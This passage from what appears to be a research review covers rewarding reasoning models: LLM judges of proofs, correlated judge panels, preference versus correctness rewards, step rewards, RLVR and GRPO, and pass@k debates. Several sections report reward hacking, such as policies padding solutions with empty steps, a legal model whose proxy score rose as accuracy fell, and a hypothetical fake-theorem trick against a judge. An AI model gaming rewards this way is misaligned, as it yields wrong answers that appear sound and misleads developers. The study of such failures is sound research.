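That prompt was one of twelve that another AI system wrote for them. The open model GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the twelve prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. So the model had the mathematical ability to find nearly all the errors, but not with any single prompt. (Another language model had located the errors beforehand using the reference solution, and Naik and colleagues checked 15 of its reports.) These prompts also made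 judges reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Using a more balanced set of prompts, and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Even a balanced accuracy near the top of this range can leave a lot of flawed proofs among those that a judge accepts. Let q be the share of proofs that are correct, t the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, and f the share of flawed ones that it accepts. Then

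flawed share of accepted proofs = (1 − q) × f / ((1 − q) × f + q × t)

Suppose a judge accepts 88% of correct proofs and 12% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. If half of the proofs are correct, 12% of the accepted ones are flawed. If only a tenth are correct, 55% of the accepted ones are flawed. The judge would therefore reward more flawed proofs than correct ones on problems that a policy rarely solves, which are the ones where it has most to learn.

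### What a reference solution adds

Judging a proof is easier with a correct proof to compare it to. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution for each of 30 Olympiad-style problems and had them grade 1,000 proofs. Three cheap open models agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 80–87% of the proofs. Passing only the proofs that all three passed raised agreement to 88%. Humans failed 66% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 66% of the time.

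On a sample of 200 proofs, the two better cheap models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of them cost about a hundredth as much as Claude. Naik and colleagues, whose judges had no reference solution, had found that the small models trailed by as much as 10 points. Grayzel attributes the difference to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out. That seems right, though the two studies also differ in their models and in their thresholds for a pass.

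Many of the remaining errors were of the more harmful kind, in which the judges passed a proof that human graders had failed. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed, about one in four of those passed by a majority vote, and more than one in three of those passed by the most lenient judge. But requiring all three judges to pass a proof also meant failing 22% of the proofs that human graders had passed, compared with 9% for the majority vote.

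Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set a harder task. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each error designed to lose particular points under the official-style marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size.

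The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 in agreement with the experts' grades, even when given the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. A few smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse when given them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

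The models also tended to grade too high. Of the four that Ospanov and colleagues examined closely, three gave on average between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many out of 7. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from about 0.45 to 0.63 with a method that has the model argue for every possible grade and then weigh the arguments, but this method needs a reference solution to work.

The sample is small, at 48 versions of six solutions, and the gap between 0.76 and the best models is not enormous. Still, the results look much worse than Grayzel's, partly because awarding partial credit is harder than deciding pass or fail. The planted errors are probably another reason. A model's own failed proof often has errors in several places, while a planted error sits in an otherwise sound argument, so a judge comparing the proof with the reference solution will find that nearly all of it matches.

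In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a study of proof style, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had models write full proofs for problems with numerical answers. They rejected any proof with the wrong final answer, then asked a judge whether the rest was complete. On 200 solutions, this two-stage filter was 93.5% accurate when measured against the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, with people settling the disagreements. The filter can't be used on problems that ask only for a proof, because they have no final answer to check.

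### Panels that share their mistakes

When a judge is unreliable, it is natural to ask several and take a vote. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

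Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors went together and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

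A panel of nine AI judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

People also disagree about Kohli's items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Proofs and programs leave less room for reasonable disagreement. But the number of effective votes was also about two on a test where judges choose the better of two answers, and the studies of mathematics suggest a similar pattern. On Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs, the majority vote did no better than its best member and cost about five times as much.

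Varying the verifiers' instructions may improve accuracy more than adding votes. When Guan and Du replaced their five differently instructed verifiers with five runs of a single general instruction, accuracy on GPT-5.2's AIME solutions fell from 82.7% to 69.3%. One run of that instruction gave 66.7%, so the four extra votes added less than 3 points. Naik and colleagues also got their gains by combining prompts for finding different kinds of error. However, all of these verifiers were copies of one model, and different instructions won't reveal a mistake in something the model consistently treats as true.

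### Fixed tests and training pressure

All of these tests use answers collected in advance from models that were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Reward training, however, reinforces any answer the judge accepts.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 wrong answers, and a judge correctly rejects 990 of them. The other ten share a trick that always works on this judge, such as citing a plausible theorem that doesn't exist. The measured false acceptance rate is 1%. A policy trained against the judge will sometimes produce the trick by chance, get a reward, and use it more. Once it uses the trick on every problem it can't solve, the judge accepts all of its wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed since the test.

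In training, the average error rate therefore matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn, and some of the errors in these studies do. A judge that fills in missing justifications, like those Naik and colleagues describe, would reward a policy for leaving out the steps it can't do. A judge that accepts whatever resembles the reference solution would reward a policy for writing proofs in the usual form that hide the difficulty in one line.

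Selecting the best of many answers puts less of this pressure on a judge than training does. In most of Guan and Du's experiments, accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates went from 1 to 16, so their verifiers remained useful at that level of selection. But the model that wrote the candidates got no feedback on which ones were selected, while a policy in training gets this feedback after every batch of answers, over thousands of batches.

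## Training experiments that compare preference signals with correctness signals

A developer with an answer key can build preference pairs in which the right answer is always preferred. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such pairs, along with pairs in which the wrong answer is preferred, and found that both kinds helped. If the first kind taught a model to be correct, the second should have made it worse.

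In one experiment, a small model, Nemotron-4B, answered 3,500 mathematics problems, and its answers were sorted into right and wrong. A larger model, Nemotron-8B, was then trained with direct preference optimisation on four sets of pairs: right over wrong, wrong over right, right over right, and wrong over wrong. The larger model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics tests before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the set. Right-over-wrong pairs helped most, and wrong-over-wrong pairs helped least, even less than pairs that taught the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones.

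### What the pairs taught

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from differences in the quality of the reasoning, which can exist even when both answers are right or both are wrong. This explanation is less convincing for pairs that rank a wrong answer above a right one, because the wrong answer usually contains the worse reasoning.

The mathematics of direct preference optimisation makes the result more puzzling still. At the start of training, each pair pushes the model's parameters in the direction

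gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in each pair initially reverses the direction of the training update. The two sets may not have been exactly the same pairs with the labels swapped, and later updates are less symmetrical. Still, improvement after training on either set suggests a cause that has little to do with which answer was preferred.

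Chance is one possible explanation for the gains, which run from 0.8 to 1.9 points and which Lee and colleagues report without margins of error. They also kept the best-performing saved version of the model from each run, which tends to raise every score a little. A run with randomly picked winners would show how much of the gain has nothing to do with preferences. Nemotron-8B also already solved 91% of the MATH problems, which left little room to improve and made this a weak test of what correctness labels can do.

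In another experiment in the paper, Lee and colleagues paired answers from two versions of the model s1, always choosing the 7-billion-parameter version's answer over the 3-billion-parameter version's without checking either. Training Nemotron-8B on these pairs helped about as much as training it on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that ranked a right answer over a wrong one. Training it only to imitate the 7-billion-parameter version's answers made it worse, so it learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the preferred answers alone.

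These unchecked pairs still favor correct answers, but only on average. On MATH, the larger s1 model is right 80% of the time and the smaller one 61%. If the training problems were similar and the two models differed in no other way, the formula of Pukdee and colleagues would give right answers a score of log(0.80/0.61), about 0.3, and wrong answers log(0.20/0.39), about −0.7. The gap is about one point, compared with 4.4 points for the answer key that was right 90% of the time.

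Training on pairs of wrong answers can also help if one answer is less wrong than the other. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues (2025), who always preferred the answer with fewer mistakes and saw gains on knowledge puzzles and on writing biographies. This result supports the rater's choice of 398 over 311 when the correct product is 408.

### When the score rises and quality falls

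Lee and colleagues stopped early partly to avoid reward over-optimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more strongly training optimises a policy for high scores, the more of its answers are ones the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised against an imitation of a rater's preferences. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much, and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised the language model against these imitations. According to the summary by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence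 from the starting model. Beyond a certain divergence, it fell while the imitation's score kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the largest gain grows in proportion to

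√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy leaves some of the benefit of the data unused. If it is much larger, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gains depend on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A √(log M) curve fitted the best gains very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If this formula holds, collecting much more data would add fairly little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. However, they chose among existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy.

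Both studies used the score of another reward model, the gold model, as the "true" quality. The studies therefore measure what a policy loses because its reward model imitates the rater imperfectly. If the gold model itself preferred polished wrong answers to plain correct ones, a policy could reach the peak gold score and still be wrong more often than when it started.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy directly in a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers to 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the measured divergence was still below 0.01, so a developer monitoring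 only divergence would have had little reason for concern.

A flawed reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on cases where quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the policy can find the answers that the reward model overrates.

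### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving answers scores that are too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. They prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and that it can sometimes be faster with a very inaccurate one.

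The reason is that reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by the variance of the scores. They show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

Ω(variance^(−1/3))

Suppose that a policy writes a right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank every pair correctly, but the variances of their scores are 0.25 and 0.0001, which makes the minimum training time about 14 times longer with the second. A developer could scale up the second model's scores, but this would also amplify any noise in them. Scaling does not help if the reward model gives different scores only to answers that the policy hardly ever writes. Because the variance depends on how often the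 policy writes each answer, a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

Correctness rewards have this problem too. If a policy solves a problem with probability a, a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong has variance a(1 − a). That is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time, about 0.001 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts, and zero for one it never solves. So on the hardest problems, even a perfect check gives almost no training signal, while a preference reward model may still score a near miss above a wild guess. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy sometimes trained a better policy than the reward it was supposed to imitate, if the proxy's scores varied more. In their setting, though, the imitated reward represents human preferences, not correctness.

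### Rewards for each step

Another way to get more information out of a hard problem is to grade each step of the solution. A process reward model does this by estimating whether the reasoning is correct so far. Its training labels are judgments of individual steps, so it isn't a preference model, although both are learned networks that output scores.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for mathematical word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps. Later projects, beginning with Math-Shepherd in 2023, automated the labelling. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a typical method in which a model continues the solution from a given step eight times, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. This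 method still requires an answer key, and it can count a bad step as correct because a strong model may recover from it.

Process reward models were good at picking the best of many finished solutions, and the natural next move was to train on their scores. Gao and colleagues started with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. They trained it with a reward for a correct final answer, alone or in combination with learned rewards:

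| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| The same, plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| The same, plus raw step scores (after one pass over the data) | 11.2% |
| The same, plus bounded step scores | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model added nothing, presumably because it only estimates something the answer key already provides. Training on the raw step scores failed badly. The scores of all the steps were added together, and even an empty step scored slightly above zero, so the policy learned to pad its solutions. One solution reached a total of 146 by ending with a long series of steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. A correct answer earned a reward of only 5 in these runs.

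Gao and colleagues fixed this in two ways. First, they capped the scores, so that a good step earns zero and a bad one loses points. They also paid each step its own score minus the score of the next step. With steps scored r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … = r₁

where the last graded step keeps its full score. The total no longer grows with the number of steps. With both changes the step scores helped, but by less than a point. On the strongest model they tested, which solved 83.3% of the problems beforehand, training with the combined reward gained only 0.08 points when the model gave its single most likely answer.

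Newer results are mixed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a very small, 494-million-parameter model on grade-school problems and got its best accuracy, 63.7%, from step rewards alone. Mixing one part step reward with nine parts outcome reward did worse than outcome rewards alone, which is odd and may not hold for larger models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) used a learned score for the quality of a model's reasoning and beat training on verified answers alone by about 2–4%. It also beat a strong process reward model that grades single steps. Step rewards could still supplement answer checks, but there is little evidence that they can replace them.

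### Training reasoning models on preferences

Developers already know how to turn human preferences into a reward, so they could try to train reasoning without correctness rewards. They would let a model reason at length, score its final answer with a preference reward model, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to a high score.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this proposal in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model previously trained only on raw text, several times, changing only the reward and the source of the prompts. Each run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts. The preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was never given a reference answer.

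| Reward and prompts | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | MBPP (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Checker, mathematics | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Preference reward model, mathematics | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Preference reward model, chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

On the easier mathematics test, the preference reward model did almost as well as the checker, even when the policy trained only on ordinary chat requests. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because answers with sound reasoning and a badly formatted result were rare from the start. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either reward. The checker kept a small lead on the AIME and on programming. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, the checker still led on MATH500 but fell behind on the AIME and no longer had a clear lead on programming.

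Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may have learned to recognize correctness to some extent from its data. This fits the JudgeBench results, where an older Skywork reward model did well on mathematics but no better than chance on programs. The policy may also have mostly learned to use abilities it already had. Training on a thousand chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4, which accounted for more than half of the eventual gain, and it can't have learned much new mathematics from those prompts.

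The runs were also short, at 60 rounds of updates, and used a mode without extended reasoning. They do not show whether a preference reward model would keep improving a policy that reasons for thousands of words, or whether the policy would eventually learn to exploit the reward model.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tried the same Skywork reward model on Qwen3-1.7B, a policy with less room to improve because it had already been trained extensively for reasoning. They trained the policy on one set of problems whose answers a rule-based program can check, and another whose answers are expressions that such a program often can't match to the reference.

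| Reward | Training problems | Average on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 |
| Preference reward model | Easy to check | 37.3 |
| Rule-based checker | Easy to check | 39.6 |
| Preference reward model | Hard to check | 36.0 |
| Rule-based checker | Hard to check | 35.7 |
| Reasoning judge trained on correctness | Hard to check | 43.4 |

On the easy-to-check problems, training with the preference reward model raised scores about half as much as training with the checker, and nearly all of that gain came from one competition, where the score rose by 10 points. Across the other four competitions, the average gain was 0.2 points with the preference reward model and 4.7 with the checker. On the hard-to-check problems, training with another preference reward model, Athene, lowered the average to 29.8.

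The most successful reward came from a judge, Qwen3-32B, that reasons about an answer before scoring it. Aggarwal and colleagues first trained the judge on about 19,000 of the policy's own answers, which a stronger model had labelled right or wrong. The judge needed no reference answers when its scores were used to train the policy. Even without training on the labels, the same judge brought the policy to 41.9, so most of the advantage came from using a large model that works through the problem. Training the judge on the labels added another 1.5 points.

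Training a base model against a preference reward model may be an inexpensive way to get much of the early improvement in mathematics. The same training has done much less for models that already reason well. A reward model that scores an answer immediately after reading it can hardly check a long derivation, whatever data it was trained on.

Preference rewards work better on tasks that have no single right answer. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model beat their checker-trained one by 31 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests. They also cite work by Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), who used a preference reward model to train models to think before answering such requests. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended reasoning switched on, on 1,000 real chat prompts. Training with the Skywork reward model raised the model's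 length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.0. Training with Athene, which had done badly on mathematics, raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 6.9% to 15.8% but lowered it from 6.4% to 4.3% on the same benchmark's hard prompts. The win rate on those prompts rose to 8.5% when a copy of the original Qwen3-1.7B instead compared the trained model's answers in pairs, reasoning before each verdict.

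## Training runs with verifiable rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers often need neither a human rater nor a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a program that checks each answer. Zhao and colleagues credit it with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use. What a model can learn from RLVR depends on what the program can verify about an answer.

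### What a checker establishes

The simplest checker finds the final answer in a model's response and compares it with the known answer. For the grade-school problems in the GSM8K collection, Lambert and colleagues counted the last number in the response as the answer. For the competition problems in MATH, they looked for the answer in three different ways, because models often ignored the required format. This broader search alone sometimes raised a model's measured score by as much as 10 points. A match shows that the answer is right, but the reasoning may still be wrong. If the correct answer is 408, a model that writes "17 × 4 = 58" and then ends with 408 earns the full reward.

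For programs, the checker runs a set of unit tests. A program that passes them may still fail on inputs they don't cover.

A formal proof system such as Lean checks the reasoning as well as the result. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the system confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This is much stronger than the other two checks, but it applies only to the theorem as written. If the person translating a problem forgets to specify that a number must be positive, the system may accept a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

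Programs can also check whether an answer obeys an explicit instruction, such as a word limit. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR tested this.

### One training step

Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. One step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
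2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is called the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

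As a formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a right answer also reinforces any mistakes in the steps leading to it. A KL penalty, also used in RLHF, and clipping keep the policy from changing too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. PPO, an older algorithm, trains an additional network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't need the additional network, which is usually about as large as the policy.

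Suppose the policy writes four answers to a hard problem and all of them are wrong. The checker scores each answer 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (The spread is also 0, so in practice the software adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then affects the policy only through the KL penalty. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a dead zone because the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

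Now let a preference reward model score the same four answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.38, so the policy moves towards the fourth answer, the most appealing of the wrong ones. The table also shows what happens if the second answer is right and the reward model's scores stay the same:

| Answer | Checker's advantage, all wrong | Checker's advantage, second right | Preference score | Preference advantage |
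|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.31 |
| Second | 0 | +1.73 | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| Third | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.53 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.58 | 1.2 | +1.31 |

Training with the checker makes the right answer more likely and the other three less likely. But the preference reward model makes the right answer less likely, because two of the wrong ones are more appealing. A better reward model would have scored the right answer highest, and both methods would then have reinforced it. Training towards the most appealing wrong answer can still help if that answer is nearly right, like 398 in the multiplication example.

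Training with a reward model and training with a checker both use relative scores. Subtracting the mean score of a group of answers cancels the arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry reward model. The checker's rewards go through the same subtraction, so a group of four right answers produces no update. But the two scores measure different things. A checker gives two answers different scores only if one passes and the other fails, while a reward model scores almost any two differently.

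Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse for the reward model. Scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12 give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, so the policy is updated just as strongly on four wrong answers with nearly equal scores. Lambert points out that, with a checker, the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of sixteen, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, but if eight are right, each has an advantage of 1. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division, which also reduces the weight of hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

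### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in November 2024, when they used it as the last stage in training their Tülu 3 models, after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They used PPO, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
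| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Following explicit instructions | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

Most of these gains are small, and Lambert and colleagues chose the final version of the smallest model by its scores on two of the three tests. The largest model's MATH score, however, fell from 63.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 59.9 after preference training, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. This is a single run, and the same preference training slightly improved the model's GSM8K score, but the MATH result is what one would expect if preferences rewarded something other than correctness. In smaller experiments on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues also found that adding a preference reward model's score to the checker's reward gave worse and noisier results than using the checker's reward alone.

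Two months later, DeepSeek published a more ambitious run in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It applied GRPO directly to a large model trained only on raw text, without first showing the model any sample solutions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, which covers the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, contrasts such checkable problems with human preferences, which are subjective and so less suited to this kind of training.

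The model, called R1-Zero, also wrote increasingly long solutions and rechecked its own steps more often, although neither was directly rewarded. AI judges tended to penalise such rechecking in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but a correctness reward doesn't depend on length, so training can reinforce rechecking if it leads to more right answers.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs. They did not publish a comparable run with a preference reward model, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows how well training with a checker can work at this scale, but not how much worse training on preferences would have worked. They also acknowledge that the raw training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have given R1-Zero a head start.

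Training of this kind has since grown substantially. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing devoted to all training after the initial pass over text rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. In one day of a production run at Microsoft, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. For such a software task, the model has to learn from a single pass or fail after about an hour and a half of work. Several developers, including Xiaomi with MiMo-V2-Flash, now train a separate specialist model for each field and then train one model to imitate them all.

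### Formal proofs as a reward

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025, using the proof system Lean to check its proofs. There were too few problems in formal language to train on, so DeepMind had a language model translate a large collection of natural-language problems into millions of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of a statement that didn't match the original problem.

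At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. On the hardest problems, every attempt could score zero, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. AlphaProof dealt with this by generating many variants of the problem and training on those, which took days of computing.

Formal checking has now reached research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted several hundred papers by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The code doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, and training a model to write proofs in prose would still require some other way to judge its reasoning.

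### New abilities or better use of old ones

A reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked into this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

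pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. The original models were also reasonably likely to produce the solutions the trained models wrote. Six different training algorithms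 gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve.

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model had one to 23. Luck therefore doesn't account for many of the solved problems, at least on easy material.

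In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They followed individual problems through training and found that some the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to training for too long. A problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of nearly 1, so further training on it can't improve that figure. It can only concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often, making rarer ones that may be needed for other problems less likely. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

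When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems for which all eight answers had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. GRPO cannot learn from such problems because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which makes every advantage zero when all the answers fail. A method that gives wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean still learns from them, because it makes all eight answers less likely and leaves more probability for answers the policy has not tried.

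Other researchers have used outside help on problems that are too hard for a model. Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then went back to GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the original models', while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. This is a large gain for so few solutions, and it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher.

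The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on grade-school problems. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The gain in pass@256 is only three problems out of 128, which is weak evidence of growth but does count against a large loss. They also planted errors in the model's solutions and tested how easily a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did equally well at every stage. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model chose its answers but not how it represented errors. But their earliest version had already had 200 steps of RLVR, and even a small model may represent errors in grade-school arithmetic well from the start.

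Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that RLVR creates complex abilities by making a model better at the simple steps they consist of. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. Raising each step to 90% raises the success rate for the whole solution to 35%. The model has learned no new steps, but someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer will reasonably call this a new ability. Pass@256 is useful for studying training, but it reflects what a user would experience only if they could generate 256 answers and always recognize a correct one.

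*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, takes the middle position that RLVR mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its competence. This fits the results above fairly well. It also fits the arithmetic of the four zeros, since RLVR has nothing to reinforce on problems far beyond that edge.

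### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models.

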